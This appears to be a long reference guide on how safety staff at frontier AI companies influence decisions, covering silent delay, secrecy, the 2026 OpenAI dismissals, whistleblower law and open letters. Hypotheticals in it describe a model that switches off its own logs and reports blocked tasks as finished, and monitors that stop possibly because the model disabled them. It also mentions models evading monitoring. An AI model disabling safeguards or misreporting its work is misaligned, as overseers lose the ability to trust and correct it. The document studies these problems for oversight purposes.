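Safety staff can be wrong about a risk, and secret resistance makes their mistakes more harmful. Suppose 20 employees could each delay a harmless project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is dangerous. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them delays it is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). When any one person can act alone, the most alarmed person decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

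Executives make mistakes too, and competition gives them a reason to underestimate risks. That is a good argument for more checks on them, but a secret delay is a poor check because nobody can correct it. If the evaluator objects openly, a colleague may point out that she tested an old version of the model, or may confirm her result and join her.

A second worry is that nobody can hold a hidden resister to account. This is especially serious in government, where an official who secretly blocks a policy may be overriding voters. An employee who resists an AI executive isn't overriding voters, since nobody elected the executive and the people his product might harm never agreed to the risk. But those people didn't choose the employee either, and they have no way of learning what she decided on their behalf.

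Discovery of a silent delay would hurt colleagues who did nothing wrong. When evaluators say that a test needs 12 days, the head of product has to take their word for it. If he has caught one of them stalling, he will wonder whether seven days would be enough. Repetition also raises the risk of discovery. If each delay has a 10% chance of being discovered, someone who stalls five times has a 41% chance of being caught at least once.

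This matters less where managers already ignore safety staff, who then have little trust to lose. O'Leary also puts part of the blame on managers, telling KU News' *How public organizations can manage dissent to avoid possible leaks, 'guerrilla government'* (2017) that the more managers suppress professionals, the more likely those professionals are to defy them. A company that wants less hidden resistance can let people decline assignments without punishment. But where a company doesn't allow this, an employee who resists in secret also puts her colleagues at risk, probably without having asked them.

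Finally, the work may go to someone less careful. A contractor who had turned down a job told Widder and colleagues that the company hired someone else, and that it might have been more ethical to take the job and do it badly. But two other engineers believed their resignations had ended projects, one because nobody left on the team had his skills and the other because the client lost confidence. Replacement is likely when the task is routine and the company is large. Even then, an employee who refuses openly can tell her replacement why, while one who stalls in secret hands over a late task without explaining her concerns.

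Together these objections leave very little room for silent delay. It could be defensible if the harm is severe and imminent, managers have blocked the ways to object openly or punish people who use them, and the delay itself would prevent the harm. A short delay might prevent it if, for example, a security fix is due in a few days, but if nothing will change in the meantime, the delay only postpones the harm.

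### One assignment, three responses

Suppose customers complain that logging slows down their tasks. The head of product wants the model to be able to pause its own logs, and a safety engineer's manager asks her to build this in three weeks. She expects the old failure to return about 150 times a day.

She could refuse openly, and her manager would probably give the work to a colleague, who would finish it three days late. She could propose a different design, in which customers choose in advance which logs to pause and the model can't change their choice. This design would take five extra days and might leave 15 failures a day, because some customers would pause too much. Or she could say nothing and work slowly. Her manager would eventually add a second engineer, and the feature would ship two weeks late. The table gives invented figures for failures in the 90 days after the planned launch.

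| Response | Delay | Failures in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| She builds it as asked | None | 13,500 |
| She refuses and a colleague builds it | 3 days | 13,050 |
| She delays in silence | 14 days | 11,400 |
| Her manager accepts the other design | 5 days | 1,275 |

A silent delay prevents more failures than a refusal that changes nothing. But a refusal, unlike a silent delay, gives the head of product a reason to drop the feature. If the chance that he drops it is above about 13%, refusing prevents more failures on average. This comparison leaves out the damage done if the delay is discovered, which would count further against delaying.

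The other design prevents far more failures than either, so she should propose it first. Her manager may still say no. One of the engineers in Widder and colleagues' study suggested a way to limit the tracking of employees' locations, and his manager agreed with the concern but said the fix was too much work. If that happens to her, she can refuse without obstructing anyone:

> I won't build the version that lets the model pause its own logs. In testing, the model switched off a log in 6 of 400 blocked tasks and reported those tasks as finished. I can start today on the version that lets customers choose which logs to pause. If you assign the original version to someone else, I will share my test results with them and answer their questions.

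She may get a poor review for this, and she should find out beforehand whether she can risk one. But her manager knows exactly what she will and won't do, and whoever takes over the work will know what to test.

The figures in the table also hold only if the feature passes the release gate. A model with the old failure would almost certainly fail the gate's test for disabled safeguards. But the head of product could argue that a log the model has permission to pause no longer counts as a safeguard. The engineer should ask the head of evaluation to settle that question in writing before anyone starts building.

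## Working under secrecy

The safety engineer could object to the log-pausing feature because her manager had told her what it was for. If he had asked her only to add a switch to one component, and another team had connected that switch to the model, she might have built it without objecting. Compartmentalisation means restricting information to the employees who need it for their task. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, has said the company became more siloed before she left. Fast-growing companies tend to become more divided anyway, so her account doesn't show how much of this was deliberate.

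Outsiders learn about secrecy at frontier developers from press reports, public statements by companies and dismissed staff, and a few interviews. Nobody has measured how often secrecy stops a safety concern from reaching the right person.

### How secrecy weakens each method

| What an evaluator wants to do | What she may lack | What she can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a problem before a decision | Knowledge that a decision is pending | Ask for a rule that every change of a certain kind comes to her team |
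| Support her finding with another team's results | Access to that team's records | Ask the team to search its own records and send her a count |
| Check her reasoning with an outside expert | Permission to describe the problem | Ask for a named contact and a written list of permitted subjects |
| Show outsiders what she achieved | Anything she can publish | Ask for a sentence in the company's safety report |

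The remedies in the last column are inferences, and each needs someone's cooperation. Not knowing about a decision does the most damage, because an employee can't ask to join a meeting she doesn't know about. Having no public record of her work does less harm at first, but it makes the employee less known elsewhere, which weakens her bargaining power.

Dividing evidence among teams can hide a problem even when nobody intends to hide it. Suppose six teams use an unreleased model for 500 work sessions each, and ordinary software faults stop the monitoring program in about one session in 1,000. Each team sees the monitor stop twice. Faults alone would cause two or more stops for a given team about 9% of the time, so each team reasonably blames a fault. Someone who could add up the counts would see 12 stops in 3,000 sessions, when faults should have caused about three. Faults alone would cause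 12 or more stops only about one time in 14,000.

### Security, commerce and avoiding criticism

Companies keep some information secret for security. A thief could use a description of how a company stores its model weights, and an attacker could use a list of what its monitors miss. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that a misaligned model might also use published details of safeguards to get round them.

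Other secrets are commercial. A rival could copy a new model architecture or infer from the computing budget that a large training run has begun. Anthropic has agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. But it told its own employees not to discuss model architectures and some other subjects with them, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

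A company may also restrict information to keep one of its decisions from looking bad. It will seldom say so, so an employee has to infer this from how the company applies the restriction. She can ask whether it covers favourable as well as unfavourable results, and whether the company would allow a summary without the sensitive details. If a team may announce that a model passed a safety test but not that it failed the same test, neither security nor commercial concerns explain the difference.

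Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deceptive behaviour in models, agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models. Under the terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the removals affect its conclusions, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An employee could propose the same rule for internal reports.

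A single fact can be both commercially sensitive and relevant to safety. A new architecture, for example, may be worth billions to a rival and also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Safety staff then need a way to discuss the effect on monitoring without describing the design, or secrecy about the design will also prevent discussion of the safety problem.

### When the most capable models stay inside

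For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, eleven of whom worked or had worked at frontier developers. The interviewers asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on governments.

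The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the looser claim that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part.

Those who expected internal use mainly argued that a released model would also speed up rivals' research. They added that computing power spent on serving customers can't go to the company's own experiments. One participant thought $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. On the other side, ten interviewees mentioned the pressure to earn revenue and satisfy investors. A company can earn revenue and still keep its strongest model for itself by selling a weaker version.

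Employees' knowledge matters more when a model is used only inside the company, because nobody else can observe what it does. When a company releases a model, customers complain about its faults, academics test it, and journalists ask questions. If only 300 employees use it, the only evidence of how it behaves comes from them and the company's automatic records, and outsiders depend on what insiders pass on.

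Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose about internal models, including how long the models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training code a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested the models' ability to fool their monitors. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both require some reporting on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues say that neither specifies this information. Employees who work with the models could answer most of these questions within a day. Outsiders also find useful information when companies give them access. For example, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new weaknesses.

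### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, as CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Much of their work was quiet influence of the kind this reference covers.

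Over the summer, staff at several AI companies had discussed new models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps, which would make them harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood Research's chief scientist at the time, wrote a draft proposal asking companies not to build models of this kind. According to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He said he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised them to speak.

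Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. A week later the company called all three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

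| Employee | Reason the employee reports being given | Employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody gave him details or a written reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked for the access to be removed, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

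Korbak's version comes from a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni's reason comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by supporters of AI whistleblowers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to The Information and say its article undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

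OpenAI disputes their account. It told the BBC that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (KBC, *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*). On 9 October its research leaders added that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account in itself.

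The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its findings, which could be because its case is weak or, just as plausibly, because it is protecting privacy or the secrets themselves. The researchers have an obvious interest in their own version, but they have given far more detail that others can check. Both sides could also be partly right, since a researcher may sincerely believe that a document contains no secrets while a security officer recognises one in it. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

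The dismissals can discourage other employees whichever account is true. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but people who don't know what conduct led to a dismissal have reason to avoid anything similar. The three asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi called those rules a key early test.

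Until such rules exist, an employee who deals with outsiders should get written permission that names the person, the subjects and the channel. An executive's spoken support is weak protection, because the executive may remember it differently after a leak. She should also avoid disappearing messages in that work. They may protect against thieves, but they delete the record that could show she shared nothing confidential.

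On 29 October, twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions about the case and asked for answers by 13 November. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), their letter also cites a New York Times report about two other employees. Months before the Hugging Face attack, they had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

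On 16 November California sued OpenAI for failing to keep its models secure, as The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. On the same day OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

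The new agreements clarify some of the rules but don't make confidential conversations much easier. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A critic told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. An evaluator with a concern should therefore try to get on the list before she has anything urgent to report.

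### Staff networks across companies

After Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic in September 2026, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google also talked with one another in office messaging channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to a dozen employees cited in a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times. Six of them said some colleagues were urging top executives to pause development.

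The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff began as an unofficial side project. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it that month. Its stated aims are to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She invited people who were staying in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. The article doesn't report how many members the group has or whether it has changed any company's decision.

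A network of safety staff at different companies can help its members without anyone revealing a secret. An evaluator can ask people elsewhere whether their companies record exceptions to release rules, or how long a manager usually takes to answer a safety finding. From their answers, she learns whether her own company is unusual and who has dealt with the same obstacle.

Messages on any channel may reach people the sender didn't expect. The employer can usually read its own messaging system. Encryption protects a chat from people outside it, but not from a member who shares it or a security officer who asks to see a member's phone. The New York Times quoted messages from a group chat of Anthropic employees within days. A sensible rule is to write nothing in a cross-company chat that would be improper to say at a public conference.

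### Why companies fear antitrust law

Two people told the New York Times that AI companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause development. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. These bans don't apply to a company that slows down on its own. But if four rivals agree to delay their next models by six months, customers wait longer for better products, and a court may treat the delay as a joint limit on output.

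Good intentions are not a complete defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Safety agreements can still be legal, though. Courts often accept common technical standards, and a shared method for testing whether models hide their reasoning restricts competition much less than a shared release date.

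Balesni's proposal that all companies avoid certain designs lies somewhere between those two, as do the common limits OpenAI's chief scientist has called for. Companies reduce the antitrust risk if they ask a government to impose the limit, because obeying a law is not a private agreement. An employee who hears that antitrust law rules out a safety proposal should ask the company's lawyers which part is the problem and what version they would approve. She should also keep release dates, prices and computing plans out of any conversation with a rival's staff, because an investigator could read those messages as evidence of a secret agreement.

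### Reporting channels and legal protection

Staff can usually raise concerns internally through a manager, the legal or compliance team, an anonymous hotline and, at some companies, a board committee. In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. In its Responsible Scaling Policy that year, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. An employee should read her company's current policy before she needs it and check who receives a report about an executive.

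The laws below protect some reports from retaliation. The table summarises the texts as the legislatures adopted them.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
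| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in general | A violation of a law or regulation | A government agency, someone with authority over them, or an employee who can investigate or correct the violation |
| EU Directive 2019/1937, extended by the AI Act | Workers, contractors, trainees, shareholders and former staff who learned of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The company's internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |

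SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she doesn't lose her protection if it turns out to be wrong.

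Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. They must give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and show the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter.

These protections have gaps. An engineer whose job doesn't include incident risk may fall outside SB 53. She would then have to rely on section 1102.5, which requires a suspected breach of law, and a serious danger may not break any law. EU law covers more kinds of people, including contractors, but it too depends on a breach. Much of the AI Act does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, so reports about an internal model may have less protection.

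Talking to an outside safety group is even riskier. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, wrote that California protects whistleblowers when they go to the government or report internally, "not when they disclose information to private third parties or the press". He knew of no law that protected sharing information with outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. According to Nolan, he had no firm opinion on the OpenAI dismissals because he did not know what the researchers had shared. EU law does protect some public disclosures, for example when an authority fails to act within the time limit or the public faces imminent danger.

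Even a protected employee can lose her job before she wins her case. The company's lawyers represent the company, so she should consult her own lawyer before she reports anything externally. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act allows her to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

### One finding and four listeners

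Suppose the unreleased model used by the six teams writes code for training its successor. An evaluator in California, whose job is to assess incident risk, has seen the monitor stop twice in her own team's 500 sessions. She doesn't know what the other five teams are working on.

She can tell colleagues on her own project everything in the record. To colleagues elsewhere, she can send a question that reveals almost nothing:

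> Could you search your team's sessions since 1 October for any in which the monitor stopped before the model finished? I only need the number of sessions and the number of stops. Please don't send me the records or tell me what the project is.

If she isn't sure whether even the monitor's existence is restricted, she should ask her manager to approve the question first. All five teams reply, and the total is 12 stops in 3,000 sessions.

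She can give her manager the whole finding and say what she wasn't allowed to see, but she should avoid claiming more than she knows. The counts make ordinary faults an unlikely explanation, but they don't show that the model stopped the monitor. A bad software update could have caused all 12 cases. She therefore asks that someone with access to all six projects read the 12 records within three days, and that a person approve the model's changes to training code until then.

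If her manager refuses or doesn't reply, she can use the company's anonymous channel, which should bring the matter to the directors. A quarterly summary could take three months to reach them, so she should mark the report urgent and ask for it to go to the board's safety committee at once. The report should give the counts, the possible harm and the decision she wants from the directors, but it can leave out the model's architecture. Writing privately to a director she knows is a worse choice because it may break company policy, and a director who isn't an employee and doesn't supervise her may not be among the recipients named in SB 53.

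Reporting to the regulator is the hardest case, because 12 unexplained stops probably don't amount to a specific and substantial danger. Later discoveries could change that. SB 53 treats it as a critical safety incident if a model deliberately deceives the company to escape monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If the records show that this happened, the company must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The evaluator can ask the legal team in writing whether the reporting period has begun, which takes little effort and is hard to ignore.

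She might instead discover that the company broke its own published safety framework, for instance by skipping a review it had promised. For a large developer, that violates SB 53 even if nobody has been hurt. She could report either discovery to the attorney general without the company's permission, though that would go beyond quiet influence. Her report should include the dates, the counts, the relevant passage of the framework and the names of the people she told. It should leave out model weights, unrelated projects and anything she obtained by bypassing a restriction.

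## Checking whether quiet influence works and when to stop relying on it

An evaluator who has spent six months on tests, memos and meetings should ask whether that work made the company's models safer. Her impression is unreliable, because she will remember the request she worked hardest on, and a friendly manager may thank her for a change he had already planned. If she later goes to a regulator or resigns, she will also want to know whether she gave the quiet methods a fair trial.

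### What to record

For each request, she can write down what she asked for, who decided and how, whether the company carried out the decision, whether the change is still in force, and how likely the change was to happen without her. Nobody has tested such a record with safety staff, but it takes a few minutes per request and guards against the most obvious mistakes. She should keep it in the company's own system because it will contain confidential details.

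A decision in the minutes doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. If the head of training agreed to remove the model's access to the logging controls, the evaluator should check the configuration of the model that shipped.

The last entry, the chance that the change would have happened without her, is the hardest to estimate. She should estimate it before she makes the request, because after a success she will be tempted to think that nobody else would have done it. Another team's written plan to make the change is good evidence that it would have happened anyway. So is a new law or customer contract that would have required it, or the same change in products whose teams she never approached. She can also ask the decision-maker what persuaded him, though he may credit her out of politeness.

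When many teams could receive the same request, a safety staff member can choose at random which to ask first. Suppose she offers 10 of 20 project teams a template that saves a protected copy of the log. A month later, 8 of those 10 teams keep a protected copy, compared with 3 of the other 10. If the offer had no effect, a gap at least this large in favour of her group would occur only about 3.5% of the time, so the offer probably made the difference. Few decisions about a flagship model allow this kind of comparison.

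### Half a year with twelve requests

Suppose she made 12 requests between January and June, and the company adopted five. All the figures are invented.

| Adopted request | Chance it would have happened anyway | Reason for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm when a log stops | 90% | The security team had already scheduled it |
| The number of failed runs in the safety report | 80% | The legal team was preparing the same request |
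| A repeat of the test after every repair | 80% | A large customer's contract asked for it |
| No release until 400 runs pass without a disabled safeguard | 20% | The head of product opposed it at first |
| No access for the model to the logging controls | 10% | Nobody else had found the failure before launch |

The company adopted five of her 12 requests (42%), but it would probably have made three of those changes without her. So she changed the outcome in about two of the 12 cases, or 17%. Adding up the chances that each change depended on her gives a similar total, 2.2.

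Suppose the company reverses one of those two in May. Her lasting influence falls to one request in 12, or 8%, and a half-year that looked moderately successful starts to look like a failure. Which change the company reverses also matters. If the head of product turns the 400-run requirement into optional advice, the current model is still protected, but the next one could ship with the same fault. If an engineer restores the model's access to the logging controls, about 150 failures a day will return, but the requirement should catch the fault before the next launch.

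A reversed change may still have done some good. A requirement that held for one launch protected the customers of that launch.

Twelve requests are also too few to reveal much about the company. With two successes in 12, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%, and with one, from almost zero to 38%. The reason for the reversal is more informative than the change in the score, because replacing a test with a better one is very different from dropping it because a rival launched a model.

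The evaluator shouldn't treat the seven refusals as final after six months. In the healthcare team that Satterstrom and her co-authors followed, ideas that the team first rejected and later adopted took at least 41 weeks. The evaluator can mark each refusal as open and set a date to revisit it.

The record will miss some of her influence, such as when a product team drops a risky feature because it knows she would test it. It can also make her look more useful than she is, so she should include any times sales staff cited her team to reassure customers about a model she considers unsafe, and any work that mainly helped the company build more capable models sooner.

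### How the company changes its employees

People can easily overestimate their part in a shared success. If five employees pressed for the same change and each claims 40% of the credit, their claims add up to 200%. Each remembers their own meetings and may never have heard about the others'.

Employees also tend to notice their influence on colleagues more readily than their colleagues' influence on them. Suppose an evaluator joins a company believing there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, while her colleagues' average estimate is 5%. If she closes 3% of the remaining gap each month, her estimate falls by less than half a percentage point in the first month. After two years it is about 12%, and she may not remember ever changing her mind.

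Some people consulted for 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) warned against these jobs for this reason. The guide says a complete reversal of someone's views is unlikely at companies that take the risks at least somewhat seriously. But it notes that employees are a biased source on their employer, because they tend to be people who believe in its decisions.

High salaries add to the pressure, as do shares that many employees keep only if they stay ("golden handcuffs"). The effect of status can be harder to notice. An evaluator whom executives invite to private meetings may take the invitations as a sign of influence, then avoid objections that could end them. She can check whether she has influence by looking at her record, which counts adopted requests rather than meetings attended.

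A safety staff member may change her mind for good reasons, since her colleagues at a frontier developer know a great deal about its models and may be right. To help tell good reasons from the company's influence, she can make a list when she joins of evidence that would make her less worried, such as a reliable way to detect deception. If she is much less worried two years later and none of that evidence has appeared, she should suspect that the company has influenced her. No published study has followed the beliefs of safety staff at frontier developers over time, so nobody knows how large this effect is.

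### Whether to stay

80,000 Hours concludes that "it's complicated" in its guide, which it last revised substantially in August 2024. It recommends some safety, security and policy jobs at frontier developers because these jobs are hard to fill and give staff better access to models, computing power and collaborators. It advises most readers to avoid jobs that mainly speed up progress towards more powerful AI, unless they trust the company's leaders a great deal.

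The guide also says that wanting to change a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a major reason for joining. It treats such influence as a bonus for someone who already expects to do good in another way. In the half-year described above, the evaluator's job is worth doing despite her weak influence if her tests would protect users without any persuasion. But if the job's value depends on persuading executives, one lasting change in 12 requests is a poor result.

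Leaving can express a complaint, but it can also remove influence inside the company. In spring 2024, several senior people left OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling highly advanced AI, citing a lack of support. OpenAI then dissolved the team. The team may have been close to collapse anyway, but the case fits Hirschman's warning that efforts to change an organization from within suffer when its most valuable members leave.

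Buck Shlegeris offered a different reason to work with companies in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (August 2025). He used "moderates" for people who, like him, look for fairly cheap measures that AI companies could adopt, and "radicals" for people who campaign for costly restrictions on AI. Moderates spend their time trying to persuade company staff, who know the subject well and notice weak arguments. Moderates also make specific requests, so they can see whether anyone acts on them. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who have less time and knowledge, so radicals face more pressure to be striking than to be accurate.

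Shlegeris didn't claim that moderates have the better strategy, and he called his views unsettled. He works outside AI companies and thought that working inside one carries substantial risks to a person's judgement, so his argument favours talking to their employees more than taking a job there.

Several replies to *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* challenged even the limited claim. One said that the better people know and like someone, the harder they find it to see that person as doing harm, and compared this to regulators who grow too close to an industry. Another argued that moderates look well informed partly because they have chosen easier questions, such as whether a cheap monitor works rather than how to govern AI. A third thought that big changes inside companies depend more on alliances than on technical knowledge. When asked whether Shlegeris's approach had succeeded,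 his side could point to AI companies that research AI control and to some extent plan to use it.

Both sides could be right about different questions. An evaluator's informed colleagues will correct her quickly if she is wrong about how often a model disables its logs, but they are much less likely to correct her about whether the company should be training the model at all, because most of them have already accepted that it should by working there. She should discuss the second question with people whose income doesn't depend on the company, as 80,000 Hours also recommends.

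Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that employees who want to stay and fight should organise, formally or informally. A company would have to take a dozen top researchers seriously if they threatened to leave together, because it could hardly replace them. Organised staff could also ask their counterparts at a rival to refuse to work on the same dangerous design. Organising in this way would be open conflict, and evaluators would have less bargaining power than the researchers who build the models.

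### What advocacy costs

Advocacy can be exhausting even when it works. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, told MIT Technology Review in 2022 that she had regular breakdowns in the job and took medical leave because of stress. 80,000 Hours says safety staff also face the stress of having to keep asking whether their own job is doing harm.

Advocacy can also harm a career, partly because it takes time. According to the guide, criticism is usually far more powerful when it comes from someone who performs well. If an evaluator spends so much time on advocacy that her tests suffer, she therefore loses her good performance reviews and some of her influence.

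Other problems may appear only after she leaves. Governments and independent testers may hesitate to hire someone who owns shares in a company they oversee. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and stopped only after a public outcry. The October dismissals reminded staff that they can also lose their jobs over how they communicate with outsiders, although the two sides disagree about what happened.

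These drawbacks matter when judging influence because they can lead an employee to give up without noticing. Suppose she makes 12 requests in one half-year and five in the next, although her tests find just as many problems. Her success rate may even rise, because she now asks only for what she expects to get. She should therefore also count the problems she decided not to raise.

### Open pressure in 2026

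The largest public statement by AI employees in 2026 posed little challenge to their employers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter with 1,171 signatures at one count, warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing such research.

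The letter did not call for a slowdown. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says people could sign it without agreeing that the time to act had come or endorsing a particular view of the dangers. That cautious wording attracted senior signatories. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer among them. It also reports that one Google signatory thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response.

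*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Sam Altman said in an interview at about the same time that the industry might have to pace development. But a company that endorses a letter its own leaders signed hasn't necessarily changed its mind. OpenAI had also disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack the week before. Quiet advocates may find the letter most useful as a public commitment to cite when they ask for something specific.

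Jacob Coxon's resignation in September was much closer to open conflict. Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining research, which builds models' basic abilities, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and he left the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, but didn't call it fake. He believed that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

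The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. He believed the company was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Several other colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns while keeping their jobs. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

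Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that public attention surged after Coxon's post and grew further when chief executives called for a slowdown. The resignation probably caused much of the early attention, because people were sharing and discussing the post itself. Its effect on the executives' calls is less clear, since some of the executives had already supported pacing in July.

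In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers and other employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, had also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

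OpenAI's spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company welcomed internal debate but ultimately based its policy on what it saw in its own technology and how fast the technology's capabilities were advancing. Sources close to the companies gave Curi a third explanation, that executives were adapting to a political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents. Once some regulation seemed inevitable, companies tried to shape it.

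All three accounts may be partly true, and the people giving them have an interest in which one is believed. Employees would like credit, and a company would rather appear to follow evidence than give in to its staff. The article also doesn't separate the effects of public criticism from those of arguments inside the company, so quiet influence may deserve some of the credit.

| Open pressure | What followed | What else could explain it |
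|---|---|---|
| The July letter | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea of pacing | Senior executives had signed it, and OpenAI had just disclosed a serious incident |
| Coxon's resignation | Amodei and other chief executives called for a slower pace | Some had already supported pacing |
| Researchers' criticism of a political group | Brockman cancelled a donation | Public opinion was turning against AI companies |
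| Employees' support for regulation | OpenAI backed two state bills | Its models had advanced, and it wanted to shape laws it expected anyway |

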